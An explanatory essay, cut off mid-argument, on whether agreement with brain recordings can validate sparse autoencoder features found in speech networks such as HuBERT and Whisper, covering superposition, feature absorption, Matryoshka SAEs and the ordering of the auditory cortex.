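# Can agreement with the brain validate the features that interpretability methods find in speech networks?

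## Speech networks, dictionary features and brain recordings

A speech network is an artificial neural network that takes recorded sound as input and learns a task such as transcribing the words. Training sets its millions of weights automatically, and interpretability research tries to work out what those weights compute. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a smaller network that breaks the activity inside the speech network into a long list of simpler components, or features. Researchers often say that these features form a hierarchy, for instance from sounds to meanings. Neuroscientists have played the same recordings to speech networks and to people, and found that a network's earlier layers best predict activity in earlier parts of the auditory system, while its later layers best predict activity further along. This suggests a possible outside check on interpretability,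 because if the brain seems to contain the same features, the SAE may have found something real.

Suppose someone trains an SAE on a speech network and finds a feature that activates when a speaker pronounces the vowel /a/. A patient with electrodes on the surface of the temporal lobe listens to the same recording, and one electrode also responds strongly to /a/. Does the second finding confirm the first?

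Saying that a network feature and an electrode "respond to the same vowel" describes both only loosely. Oganian, Bhaya-Grossman and colleagues (2023), in *Vowel and formant representation in the human auditory speech cortex*, recorded from eight Spanish-speaking patients while they listened to sentences. Of 359 electrodes that responded to speech, 116 responded differently to different vowels. Each of these responded most strongly to one vowel and gave graded, weaker responses to the other four. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, found network features whose activity correlates with scalp recordings. Many of those features are active mostly on one vowel, but only on some of its occurrences. How much a match between a feature and an electrode is worth therefore depends on exactly what the feature is and what the electrode picks up.

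### From sound to activation vectors

Two speech networks, HuBERT and Whisper, serve as the main examples. They have nearly the same shape and very different training.

HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte et al., 2021) takes in the raw waveform at 16,000 numbers per second. Seven convolution layers, which slide small filters along the signal, shorten it by a factor of 320, leaving one vector every 20 milliseconds, or 50 per second. Given the filter widths, each vector depends on only 25 milliseconds of sound. The base version then has twelve transformer layers, each of which takes in the whole sequence and outputs one of the same length, with 768 numbers per vector. Each layer uses self-attention, which lets every position draw on information from every other position, so from the first transformer layer onward a vector can depend on the whole input.

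HuBERT learns without transcripts. Hsu and colleagues first sorted short frames of sound into 100 clusters by acoustic similarity. They then masked stretches of ten frames (a fifth of a second) and trained the network to predict from the surrounding sound which cluster each masked frame belonged to. Next, they repeated the process with 500 clusters computed from the sixth transformer layer of the network they had just trained. They trained the base version on 960 hours of English audiobooks. They argue that the prediction task forces the network to learn both what speech sounds are like and which sounds tend to follow which.

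Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained Whisper to transcribe speech, using 680,000 hours of internet audio paired with text. Its input is a spectrogram, a record of the energy in 80 frequency bands, computed over 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds. Two convolution layers halve the rate, again giving one vector per 20 milliseconds. Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments, so each segment becomes 1,500 vectors, and the encoder keeps that number through all its layers. The small version has twelve encoder layers and a width of 768, the same as HuBERT base. A second stack of layers, the decoder, generates the text from the encoder's output. Aparin and colleagues trained their SAEs on the encoder.

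An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one moment of input. In these two networks it has 768 entries, one for each artificial neuron in the layer. Whisper small produces 18,000 activation vectors for half a minute of speech, 1,500 at each of twelve layers.

Two properties of these vectors affect any comparison with brain recordings. First, neighbouring vectors describe partly the same sound, because their windows overlap. *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) calculates that even if every second Whisper vector is discarded, the remaining ones still overlap across about 62% of the input. Fifty vectors per second therefore provide considerably fewer than fifty independent observations. Second, self-attention in HuBERT and in Whisper's encoder runs in both directions, so the vector for the start of a vowel can carry information about the consonant after it. A listener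 at that point can only guess the consonant. Aparin and colleagues give this as a possible reason why some of their features align with brain activity at almost no delay, which would otherwise be too short for the brain to respond to the sound.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Reading an activation vector one neuron at a time has had some success, but many neurons are active for several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) works from the hypothesis that this is caused by superposition. A layer with 768 neurons has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. If more features than that are useful to the network, it can give each feature its own direction that is only roughly at right angles to the others, and the features then share neurons.

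A layer with two neurons is enough to show how superposition works and where it fails. The two activations define a plane, which can hold three feature directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −½, which a threshold at zero removes. The layer can therefore store three features in two neurons without error as long as only one is active at a time. When the first two are active together, each reads as ½, half its true strength. When all three are active, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at any one moment.

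That condition is also what gives an SAE its chance. If each activation vector is the sum of a few directions out of a long list, one can try to recover the list by searching for directions that rebuild every vector from a few entries. The SAE does this in two steps. An encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix and adds a constant to each result, which gives one number per dictionary entry, and a function σ sets most of these numbers to zero:

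f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

A decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from what is left:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

In the SAEs of Aparin and colleagues, x has 768 entries and f has 6,144, eight times as many. W_enc is thus a matrix of 6,144 rows and 768 columns, and W_dec has the opposite shape. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the 768-dimensional activation space. Writing d_j for column j, the second equation becomes a sum:

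x̂ = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_6144 d_6144

A dictionary feature is one entry in this list, consisting of a direction d_j (a column of W_dec) and its activity level f_j at each moment. "The /a/ feature" means a feature whose activity level happens to rise during /a/.

On average 50 of the 6,144 features are active per vector, fewer than one in a hundred. The function σ enforces this number directly. Given a batch of n vectors, it keeps the 50 × n largest values in the whole batch and sets everything else to zero, so a complicated moment of sound can use more than 50 features and a simple one fewer. Training then adjusts both matrices to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² as small as possible. Cunningham and colleagues had reached sparsity by another road. Their σ removed only negative values, and they added a penalty to the loss:

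‖x − x̂‖² + α(|f_1| + |f_2| + …)

A larger α reduces the number of active features but makes the reconstruction worse. Aparin and colleagues trained one SAE per layer, each on just under 2,800 hours of audio (about 40% speech, 45% music and the rest other sounds).

Reconstruction alone would not identify a network's features, because any 768 linearly independent directions can rebuild every activation vector perfectly if all of them may be active at once. Only the sparsity requirement favors one dictionary over another, and it assumes that the network's own features are sparse. The loss doesn't measure whether a direction represents a vowel or whether later layers use it. Cunningham and colleagues set up the problem with a list of "ground truth network features" and hope that the dictionary will contain a close match for each, but nobody has that list for a real network.

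This is why the vowel feature that is active on only some instances of its vowel is hard to judge. It could be a flaw in the dictionary or a narrower feature than its label suggests. Cunningham and colleagues found a case of the second kind in a language model. One feature was active almost only on apostrophes but missed many of them, and other features in the same dictionary covered some of those, one for endings like "'ll" and another for endings like "n't". Someone who looked only at the first feature might have called it an unreliable apostrophe detector. Such a pattern is easier to see in text, where one can read the contexts, than in a few hundred instances of /a/ spoken by different people next to different consonants. That is partly why a brain recording of the same sounds is attractive.

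### What the recordings pick up

From here on, "neuron" means a living brain cell that sends out electrical pulses, or spikes. None of the three usual recording methods isolates a single neuron in a listening human.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen rather than electrical activity. These changes follow neural activity because active tissue draws in fresh blood. According to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, a voxel, the small block of tissue that yields one measurement, is usually several millimetres across, and the response peaks four to five seconds after the event that caused it. *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* gives the width of the response as about three seconds. In that time, HuBERT produces 150 activation vectors per layer and a speaker produces perhaps a dozen vowels.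 *The Brain from Within* puts the number of neurons in the smallest cube of grey matter that fMRI measures in the millions, which is best taken as a rough order of magnitude. The advantage of fMRI is that it records from the whole brain at once, in healthy volunteers.

Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that surgeons place directly on the surface of the brain, usually to locate the source of a patient's epileptic seizures. Who takes part and where the electrodes go depend on medical need. *Converging Evidence From Electrocorticography and BOLD fMRI for a Sharp Functional Boundary* describes clinical grids with electrodes 2.3 millimetres wide and 10 millimetres apart; research teams also use denser grids. Each electrode picks up signal from little more than the tissue beneath it. *Comparison of tuning properties of gamma and high-gamma power* estimates this at about 3 millimetres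 of cortex in visual areas. The usual measure is high-gamma power, the strength of the signal at frequencies between roughly 70 and 150 cycles per second. Researchers prefer it because it follows the rate of spiking more closely than anything else an ECoG electrode records. It is also fast enough to show the response to a single vowel. In the recordings of Oganian and colleagues, that response peaked 100 to 150 milliseconds after the vowel began, or five to seven activation vectors later.

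One ECoG electrode sums the activity of thousands of neurons, and neurons at the same spot can be tuned to different speech features. For *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* (2023), Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues inserted probes with 384 recording channels at nine sites in the temporal lobes of eight patients during surgery, and separated out the spikes of 685 neurons. Every site had a dominant type of tuning, for example to vocal pitch or to a class of speech sounds. But the dominant type accounted for only 25% to 62% of the variance that the researchers could assign to one type of speech feature alone, and neurons with other preferences at the same site accounted for the rest. In one patient, they compared 117 neurons with an ECoG electrode that had earlier sat over the same place. The electrode's high-gamma power correlated with neurons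 at all depths of the cortex, and the significant correlations averaged about 0.5.

Finer recordings, from single neurons, also give little evidence of the single-vowel response that the electrodes lacked. Leonard and colleagues describe neurons that respond to nasal sounds such as /m/ and /n/, others that respond to fricatives such as /s/ and /f/, and others that respond to vowels made with the tongue high and forward. Each of these neurons responded to a group of related sounds rather than to one phoneme.

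Electroencephalography (EEG) records from the scalp and needs no surgery. It matches ECoG's millisecond timing, but the skull and scalp blur the signal badly. *Social Cognition in Schizophrenia* states that each electrode integrates over about 10 square centimetres. Aparin and colleagues compared their features with EEG from one electrode, so a correlation links a feature to a moment in the brain's response but gives almost no information about where in the brain that response arises.

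### The route of speech through the brain

The auditory nerve carries sound signals from the inner ear to the brainstem. From there they pass through the inferior colliculus in the midbrain and then the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to Heschl's gyrus, a fold on the upper surface of the temporal lobe that contains the primary auditory cortex. The superior temporal gyrus lies next to Heschl's gyrus, along the outer side of the lobe. Oganian and colleagues and Leonard and colleagues recorded there. Most ECoG work on speech also takes place there, because a grid on the brain's surface reaches it easily.

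Neurons respond to different features of sound at different stages of the auditory pathway. Those in the primary auditory cortex tend to prefer a narrow band of frequencies. In the superior temporal gyrus, the neurons that Leonard and colleagues recorded responded across four octaves on average, and most had several preferred frequencies. Responses at later stages also depend on longer stretches of sound. Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues (2023) estimated these lengths in *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* at under 100 milliseconds for the auditory nerve and midbrain, about 200 in Heschl's gyrus, and 300 or more at some sites in the superior temporal gyrus. The two cortical estimates come from ECoG. Surface electrodes cannot reach the nerve or midbrain, so Li and colleagues used simulated neurons for those.

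Vowels differ mainly in their two lowest formants, the frequencies at which the speaker's mouth and throat resonate. Electrodes over the superior temporal gyrus mostly respond to a zone of formant values, such as a high first formant combined with a low second one. Their responses also adjust for the speaker, so the same absolute frequencies count as high in one voice and low in another. When Oganian and colleagues trained a classifier to tell pairs of vowels apart, it did better with all the electrodes together than with the best single ones. The average gain was modest, between about 2 and 9 percentage points, and they attributed it to electrodes with different zones contributing different information. The vowel is spread over many sites in the cortex, much as superposition would spread it over many neurons in a layer. An SAE is meant to recover the network's representation of the vowel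 as a single direction. The signal from one electrode has not been through any similar process, so we should not expect even a perfect /a/ feature to have a matching electrode that responds perfectly to /a/.

Speech also engages areas beyond the superior temporal gyrus, some lower and further forward in the temporal lobe and others in the frontal lobe, which process words, sentences and meaning. Signals seem to take more than one route through the auditory areas. Heschl's gyrus has separate connections to the front and back of the superior temporal gyrus, and Leonard and colleagues suspect that some signals reach the superior temporal gyrus directly from the thalamus. *Formant Space Reconstruction From Brain Activity in Frontal and Temporal Regions* reports that activity tracks the formants of heard vowels both in the superior temporal cortex and in part of the inferior frontal cortex, well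 outside the auditory areas. A feature that tracks formants could therefore match recordings from either place.

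## Three things called a feature hierarchy

The last sound of the word "cats" is a burst of high-frequency noise. It is also a fricative (a consonant made by forcing air through a narrow gap), specifically an /s/, and here it marks the plural. Most people would say that these four descriptions run from lower to higher in some sense. But researchers use the word "hierarchy" for at least three different orderings of this kind, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

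### Ordering features by layer

A depth hierarchy orders features by the layer at which they appear. In HuBERT, such a hierarchy would have a noise feature in the convolution layers, features for fricatives and for /s/ in the lower or middle transformer layers, and a plural feature further up. The architecture determines part of this order. A vector from the convolution layers depends on at most 25 milliseconds of sound, and 25 milliseconds from the middle of an /s/ contain almost nothing to show whether the word is "cats" or "bus". A plural feature therefore cannot appear there. The twelve transformer layers have no such limit, so any order among them has to come from training.

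The layer where a feature "appears" is not always clear. A transformer layer adds its result to the vector it received, so a direction that represents noise at the second layer may still do so at the twelfth. Researchers also usually train a separate SAE for each layer, as Aparin and colleagues did, and must then match entries in one layer's dictionary to entries in the next layer's. Still, the network computes its layers in a fixed order, so the third layer can influence the fourth but not the reverse.

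### Splitting and absorption

A granularity hierarchy orders the features in one dictionary from general to specific, with each general category including the more specific ones. For example, noisy sounds include fricatives and slammed doors, and fricatives include /s/ and /f/. All these features can come from the same layer.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) explains that ordinary SAEs handle such nested features badly. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one feature into several. In the paper's example, separate features for periods, commas and question marks may replace a general punctuation feature. The equivalent in a speech network would be separate features for /s/, /f/ and "sh" replacing a fricative feature.

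In feature absorption, the general feature remains, but it is no longer active on some of its cases because a more specific feature covers them. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 entries, one feature was active on "she", "her" and "girl" and on female names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 entries, the corresponding feature was not active on "Lily", which had its own feature. Someone who looked only at the larger dictionary might conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name.

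Absorption and splitting both follow from the sparsity requirement. Let p be the direction that a speech network uses for fricatives, and let c be the direction for whatever sets /s/ apart from the other fricatives. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. During an /s/, the activation vector is p + c. A dictionary that contains p and c rebuilds this vector exactly, with two active features at strength 1. A dictionary that contains p and the merged direction (p + c)/√2 also rebuilds it exactly, with one active feature at strength √2. The penalty that Cunningham and colleagues used is 2α for the first solution and about 1.41α for the second. Training therefore favours the second, which produces absorption, because the fricative feature is inactive during every /s/. Splitting occurs if the dictionary has room for a merged direction for every fricative, because p is then never used alone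 and disappears from the dictionary.

How general the features look thus depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. Bussmann and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues found that when the dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the larger one's entries represent anything new. The rest are variants of entries in the smaller one. Absorption may also explain the incomplete apostrophe and vowel features described earlier.

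### An order that the loss imposes

The Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is meant to keep general and specific features side by side. It has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary SAE, but its training loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions. Each reconstruction uses only the first m entries of the dictionary:

x̂_m = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m

loss = sum of ‖x − x̂_m‖² over all chosen values of m

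This leaves out a small auxiliary term. In their main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,536 entries and set m to 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 features must therefore rebuild the activation vector as well as possible without the rest.

Now suppose the fricative feature p is among the first 2,048 and the specific /s/ feature comes later. If p is inactive during an /s/, the smallest reconstruction contains neither p nor c, and its squared error is ‖p + c‖² = 2. If p stays active, only c is missing and the error is 1. Absorption still saves one active feature, but it now makes the smallest reconstruction worse.

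The method works well on the problem it was designed for. Bussmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on layer 12 of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B and tested them on a simple family of general features, such as "this word begins with E". With an average of 40 active features, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an SAE with the same sparsity rule but no nesting. The nested SAE needed one feature per letter, while the ordinary one needed three. However, its reconstruction explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) accepts these gains but argues that some redundancy and instability remain.

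Bussmann and colleagues also tested nested training on artificial data generated from a known tree of features, where a child feature could occur only together with its parent. In the ordinary SAE, a parent feature was inactive whenever one of its children was active. The Matryoshka SAE recovered both the parents and the children, so nested training can find a tree that exists. But it also produces an order when there is no tree, because for any set of vectors, some choice of 2,048 directions rebuilds them better than others. The order alone therefore does not show that the network has a hierarchy. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies the same loss to vectors that summarise the behaviour of a recommender system's users, and it too describes the hierarchy as something the objective "imposes".

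The network determines which features come early. If a fricative direction lands in the first group, that reflects how often the direction is active and how much of the activation vector it accounts for. This order ranks features by how useful they are for reconstruction, which can differ from whether one category contains another. For example, a direction for the loudness of the recording might easily land in the first group of a speech dictionary, although loudness is not a broader category that contains /s/. The loss also doesn't tie a specific feature to any particular parent, so claiming that the features form a tree requires a separate check that the fricative feature is active on every /s/ and every /f/. The researcher also chooses the boundaries between the groups. For another analysis in the same paper, Bussmann and colleagues ended the first group at 2,304 entries and the whole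 dictionary at 36,864.

Some evidence suggests that nested features suit the network better. When Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructed vectors back into the language model, it predicted text about as well as it did with ordinary SAEs, at least when many features were active, even though the nested reconstructions were less accurate. This supports the dictionary as a whole but doesn't settle whether the order of its features belongs to the network. Better evidence for that would be that later layers use the general direction, so that removing it impairs the network's handling of both /s/ and /f/.

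### Ordering areas of the brain

A cortical hierarchy orders brain areas, so a feature's place in it depends on which areas respond to that feature. The noise burst belongs early, in Heschl's gyrus or before it. Leonard and colleagues found neurons in the superior temporal gyrus that respond to fricatives. Those neurons responded to groups of related sounds, so /s/ by itself has no obvious stage. The plural ending presumably depends on areas that process words and grammar.

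Researchers rank the areas by anatomy, by how soon they respond, or by how long a stretch of sound influences their response. Ranking by anatomy means counting steps from the ear or measuring distance from the primary auditory cortex. But *Auditory cortex anatomy reflects multilingual phonological experience* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on a functional map of the human auditory cortex, and that some people have one Heschl's gyrus while others have two or more. Khalighinejad, Patel and colleagues (2021), in *Functional characterization of human Heschl's gyrus in response to natural speech*, recorded from eight patients and found that tuning to frequency weakened and the representation of phonemes grew stronger from the inner rear end of the gyrus to its outer front end. An electrode in Heschl's gyrus can therefore sit at an earlier or a later stage.

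### Serial or parallel?

On the classical account, the primary auditory cortex in Heschl's gyrus analyses sound and passes the results to the superior temporal gyrus. If so, Heschl's gyrus should respond first, and disturbing it should disturb the perception of speech. Hamilton, Oganian and colleagues (2021) tested both predictions in *Parallel and distributed encoding of speech across human auditory cortex*. Heschl's gyrus lies in a deep fold that ordinary electrode grids on the brain's surface cannot reach. Some operations require surgeons to open that fold, and they can then lay a grid on the upper surface of the temporal lobe. Hamilton and colleagues used such grids, along with electrodes inserted into the tissue, to record from 636 sites in the left hemispheres of nine patients while they listened to sentences and pure tones.

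The inner rear part of Heschl's gyrus, the neighbouring planum temporale and a small zone at the back of the superior temporal gyrus all responded quickly to sentences, and their onset times did not differ significantly. The rest of the superior temporal gyrus responded later. The small zone still differed from primary cortex. It responded strongly at the start of a sentence and weakly afterwards, and most of its tone-tuned sites had several preferred frequencies, while sites in Heschl's gyrus tended to have one.

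Hamilton and colleagues then applied small electrical currents in seven patients. At 20 sites on the upper surface of the temporal lobe, including Heschl's gyrus, the current made patients hear sounds such as running water or buzzing, but it didn't stop them from understanding and repeating words at any of these sites. At 17 sites on the outer side of the superior temporal gyrus, the current didn't make patients hear sounds. When the researchers presented words during stimulation at 14 sites there, patients struggled to understand them. A typical report was "I could hear you speaking but can't make out the words". In a separate case, surgeons destroyed a 33-year-old man's left Heschl's gyrus to stop his seizures, and he still understood speech normally. Hamilton and colleagues propose that the superior temporal gyrus receives its own input from the thalamus and may not need the primary cortex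 for speech.

The main weakness is that all the stimulation and surgery affected only one hemisphere. Signals could have travelled from the right Heschl's gyrus to the right superior temporal gyrus and then crossed to the left, as Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge. They also allow for serial processing at longer delays, in the middle and front of the superior temporal gyrus. Equal onset times show only that Heschl's gyrus does not trigger the first response in the rear zone, and it could still influence all of the zone's later activity.

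Later work extended and complicated the parallel account. Hullett, Leonard and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel encoding of speech in human frontal and temporal lobes*, compared the superior temporal gyrus with three frontal areas in 17 patients. Fewer frontal sites responded to speech, and their responses were weaker, but the fastest began as early as the fastest temporal ones, often within 80 milliseconds. Frontal sites with onsets under 200 milliseconds also had the same tuning to frequency and timing as their temporal counterparts, and a model based on sound predicted their responses better than one based on word meanings. Hullett and colleagues infer that the thalamus and primary cortex connect directly to the frontal lobe, in addition to the classical pathway, but they call their brain-scan evidence for these direct connections exploratory.

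*Causal evidence from invasive recordings reveals distributed acoustic feature encoding* (Hect, Silliman and colleagues, 2026) reports a stimulation result that fits less easily with the earlier one. In a single nine-year-old patient, responses in Heschl's gyrus and the rear of the superior temporal gyrus again showed no significant difference in onset. But stimulating either site made her worse at telling voices from other sounds, and by similar amounts. This is weak evidence against the findings of Hamilton and colleagues, because they tested words and because surgeons had removed much of this girl's left auditory cortex when she was three. A pulse at one site also produced a response at the other within about 50 milliseconds, so stimulating Heschl's gyrus may have disturbed the other area too. Hect and colleagues conclude only that the circuit as a whole is necessary.

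Other researchers still describe a hierarchy, usually based on a different criterion. *Stimulus-driven and behavior-driving activity along the cortical auditory hierarchy* (2026) uses dependence on the listener's task as one mark of a higher area, since the task has little effect on responses in the primary cortex. Li and colleagues wrote that response times and integration windows would suggest a serial pathway. Edward Chang co-wrote the Li paper as well as the studies by Hamilton and Hullett, so the division is not simply between rival laboratories.

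The clearest evidence for an ordering comes from the integration window, the span of time within which a sound can alter a response. *Time-yoked integration throughout human auditory cortex* (Norman-Haignere, Keshishian and colleagues, 2024) measured it by playing the same snippet of speech between different neighbours. If the snippet is longer than the window, the neighbours make no difference to the response at some moment. In 112 electrodes from 16 patients, the median window was 75 milliseconds close to the primary cortex, 130 further out and 266 in the most distant group. *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information* (2025) reports a similar pattern in single neurons in ferrets, with windows two to three times longer outside the primary areas. An earlier version of that study, *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information within constrained temporal windows*, concludes that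 the longer computations use the output of the shorter ones. Longer windows alone cannot establish this, because an area with its own input from the thalamus could also integrate over a long time.

### Where the orderings disagree

Network depth and cortical order also diverge in how the windows respond to the speed of speech. Norman-Haignere and colleagues slowed speech down or sped it up without changing its pitch, so that every /s/, syllable and word lasted three times as long in the slow version as in the fast one. They calculated an index that is 0 if a window keeps the same length in milliseconds and 1 if it stretches threefold along with the speech. The index was close to its overall value of 0.04 throughout the auditory cortex. They ran the same test on DeepSpeech2, a transcription network. Its early layers had short windows of fixed length, and its late layers had long ones that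 stretched considerably with the speech. An untrained copy showed no such change from layer to layer.

Later stages integrate over longer periods in both systems, but a late network layer adjusts that period to the length of the speech sounds and the auditory cortex hardly does. A feature that covers "the /s/ and the syllable before it" at any speaking rate could therefore exist in the late layers and have no counterpart at these electrodes, though it might have one elsewhere in the brain. *Temporal integration in human auditory cortex is predominantly yoked to absolute time* (2024), a longer account of the experiment, reports that the method could not measure the integration windows of several seconds that probably occur beyond the auditory cortex.

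Depth and granularity can also vary separately. All 65,536 features in the main experiment of Bussmann and colleagues came from a single layer, so they differed in granularity but not in depth. A feature for the plural ending should appear later in a network than one for /s/, because recognising the plural takes more context. It is not a special case of the /s/ feature, though, because the plural of "dog" ends in /z/. The two features overlap, but neither includes the other.

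The cortical criteria also sometimes disagree. The fast frontal sites that Hullett and colleagues describe are late by classical anatomy but early by response time, and their acoustic tuning resembles the tuning expected of an early stage. If a fricative feature matched such a site, its rank in the cortical hierarchy would depend on which criterion the researcher used.

A match between layer depth and cortical region is not by itself evidence about feature granularity. Researchers establish the match by predicting brain responses from whole activation vectors, one layer at a time, without using a dictionary. Suppose the tenth layer predicts the superior temporal gyrus best. A small SAE trained on that layer might produce a single fricative feature, while a large one might produce separate features for /s/, /f/ and "sh". The tenth layer's result would be the same in both cases, so it cannot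 favour either dictionary.

Testing granularity against the brain requires comparing features within the same layer. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) did this in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, using a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, and found that the most general features predicted brain responses best. They call the SAE's features "hierarchically organized", but the order runs from general to specific within a single layer's dictionary (layer 12 in most of their analyses), so the finding is not evidence for or against a depth hierarchy.

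## What it would take for the brain to validate a feature

A feature's place in a hierarchy is only one of the things that researchers claim about it. Suppose an SAE trained on HuBERT's sixth layer yields a feature that is active during /a/, and someone writes that "the network has an /a/ feature". That sentence can bundle together as many as five claims:

1. Presence: the layer's activation vectors contain enough information to tell /a/ from other sounds.
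2. Unit: the feature's direction is one that the network itself works with, and not a product of the SAE's sparsity rule, dictionary size or random starting point.
3. Label: the feature follows /a/, and not something that often comes with /a/, such as a raised voice.
4. Use: later layers respond to the feature, so removing it changes what the network does.
5. Order: the feature belongs where the researcher puts it, for instance after features for single frequencies and before features for words.

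Some of these claims can be true while others are false. In the earlier example of absorption, two different dictionaries rebuilt every /s/ exactly. Information about /s/ was present either way, but at most one of the dictionaries can be the network's own set of directions.

Showing that a feature is present in a speech network does not require brain data, because a simple classifier trained on the network's activation vectors can establish it. Presence is also a weak claim. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) gives the example of one picture of a cat and one of a dog. The two pictures already produce different patterns in the retina, so a classifier that tells them apart from activity in some brain area reveals almost nothing about how that area represents animals. A better test trains the classifier on some cats and dogs and tries it on others, but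 even if the classifier succeeds, the area may be responding to the shape of the ears or eyes.

That last worry is about the label, and researchers can test a vowel feature's label in a similar way, with new speakers, new neighbouring consonants and artificial vowels. A brain recording can help a little if they already know what the electrode responds to. Most of the vowel electrodes that Oganian and colleagues recorded respond to a zone of formant values. A close match with one of those would suggest that the network feature also responds to a zone, and that "/a/" is the wrong label for it.

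Testing whether a network uses a feature requires experiments on the network. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, found SAE features in three multimodal language models that predicted fMRI responses, then set those features to zero. This made predictions of the brain responses worse for all three models, but they report a loss of accuracy on a benchmark for only one. The fMRI recordings helped to choose the features, but only removing them could show whether a model needed them.

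A network's layers already show the order in which its features appear. Comparing the network with the brain could show that a second system goes through a similar sequence, which would mean the sequence is not specific to one architecture. The comparison could not show that the two systems have similar granularity unless it compared features within a layer.

Outside evidence would help most with the unit claim, since good reconstruction cannot settle it and some researchers reject it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay on image and language models, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition and that individual artificial neurons are the interpretable units. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neurons have one main function, often with minor related ones. If speech networks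 are similar, Whisper's features don't need an SAE to separate them, and many of the directions an SAE finds may be artifacts of the SAE rather than units of Whisper.

An outside standard is also more useful now that interpretability findings are being put to practical use. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks fully by decomposing them into components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has turned towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning. An error about what a component represents does more harm when a monitor depends on it. Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* for using objective tasks to decide whether a finding holds up. Methods other than SAEs need outside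 checks too. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a system to describe activation vectors in words, but the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so they checked their findings with independent methods.

### The argument and its premises

Written out in full, the case for letting the brain validate features looks like this:

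1. The auditory cortex processes speech in known, ordered stages.
2. Features from successive layers of a speech network predict successive stages.
3. Such agreement would be unlikely if the features were artefacts of the SAE.

Therefore the features are real units of the network, and their order is real as well.

There is good reason to treat agreement with the brain as evidence for a feature, since nobody fitted HuBERT or its SAE to brain data. HuBERT learned from audiobooks, while evolution and years of hearing shaped the listener's auditory system. If a direction is only an artefact of choosing a dictionary of 6,144 entries, it is hard to see why a patch of cortex, which has no such setting, would respond in the same way.

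The idea that capable systems tend towards the same representations also supports the argument. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, networks that differ in architecture, training data, objective and type of input converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data. Zhang and colleagues extend this idea to the brain, citing work in which networks trained on visual tasks predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques, and more capable language models predicted human brain activity better. If there is one good way to represent speech, and both the network and the brain are close to it, a feature that appears in both is probably part of that representation.

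But a network and a brain could share a model of reality without dividing it into the same units. Two maps of a city can show all the same distances while one divides the city into parishes and the other into postal districts. Similarly, a network and a brain could represent the same sounds as alike but divide them up differently, and the unit claim is about the division. Zhang and colleagues themselves write that convergence appears to be conditional, and that predicting brain responses well does not establish a shared mechanism.

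The premise about ordered stages is partly true. *Sparse high-dimensional decomposition of non-primary auditory cortical receptive fields* reports evidence for it in ferrets. Features modelled on the primary auditory cortex predicted the responses of neurons in a secondary area better than the sound's spectrogram did, but had no such advantage for neurons in the primary cortex itself. This is what one would expect if the secondary area builds on the results of the primary one, although it could also compute similar features from its own input. The parallel routes that Hamilton and colleagues and Hullett and colleagues found are evidence against the premise, as is the disagreement between rankings by anatomy, by delay and by integration window. Visual processing is not strictly ordered either. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that about a third of all possible pairs of areas in the primate visual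 cortex are directly connected, so signals can skip stages or return to earlier ones.

Most of the evidence for the premise about layers and stages concerns whole activation vectors, but the argument depends on the premise holding for individual features. A layer can predict a brain area well even if many of its features match nothing there. Testing features individually also means comparing many pairs, which can produce many chance matches. With 6,144 features and 359 electrodes, there are about 2.2 million pairs, so a threshold that one pair in a thousand passes by chance would produce about 2,200 false matches.

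The argument depends most on the premise that artefacts would be unlikely to agree with the brain, and this premise looks weak. The SAE builds its artefacts from activation vectors that the network computed from the same sound the patient heard, so they are not noise. The merged direction (p + c)/√2 from the absorption example is active during every /s/, so an electrode that responds to fricatives would correlate with it, whether or not the network ever uses that direction as a unit. Artefacts from early and late layers would even line up with the brain in the right order, because an SAE can only divide up the information in the layer it was trained on.

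### What one agreement is worth

How far a result should change someone's mind depends on two probabilities: that of the result if the claim is true, and that of the same result if the claim is false. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds:

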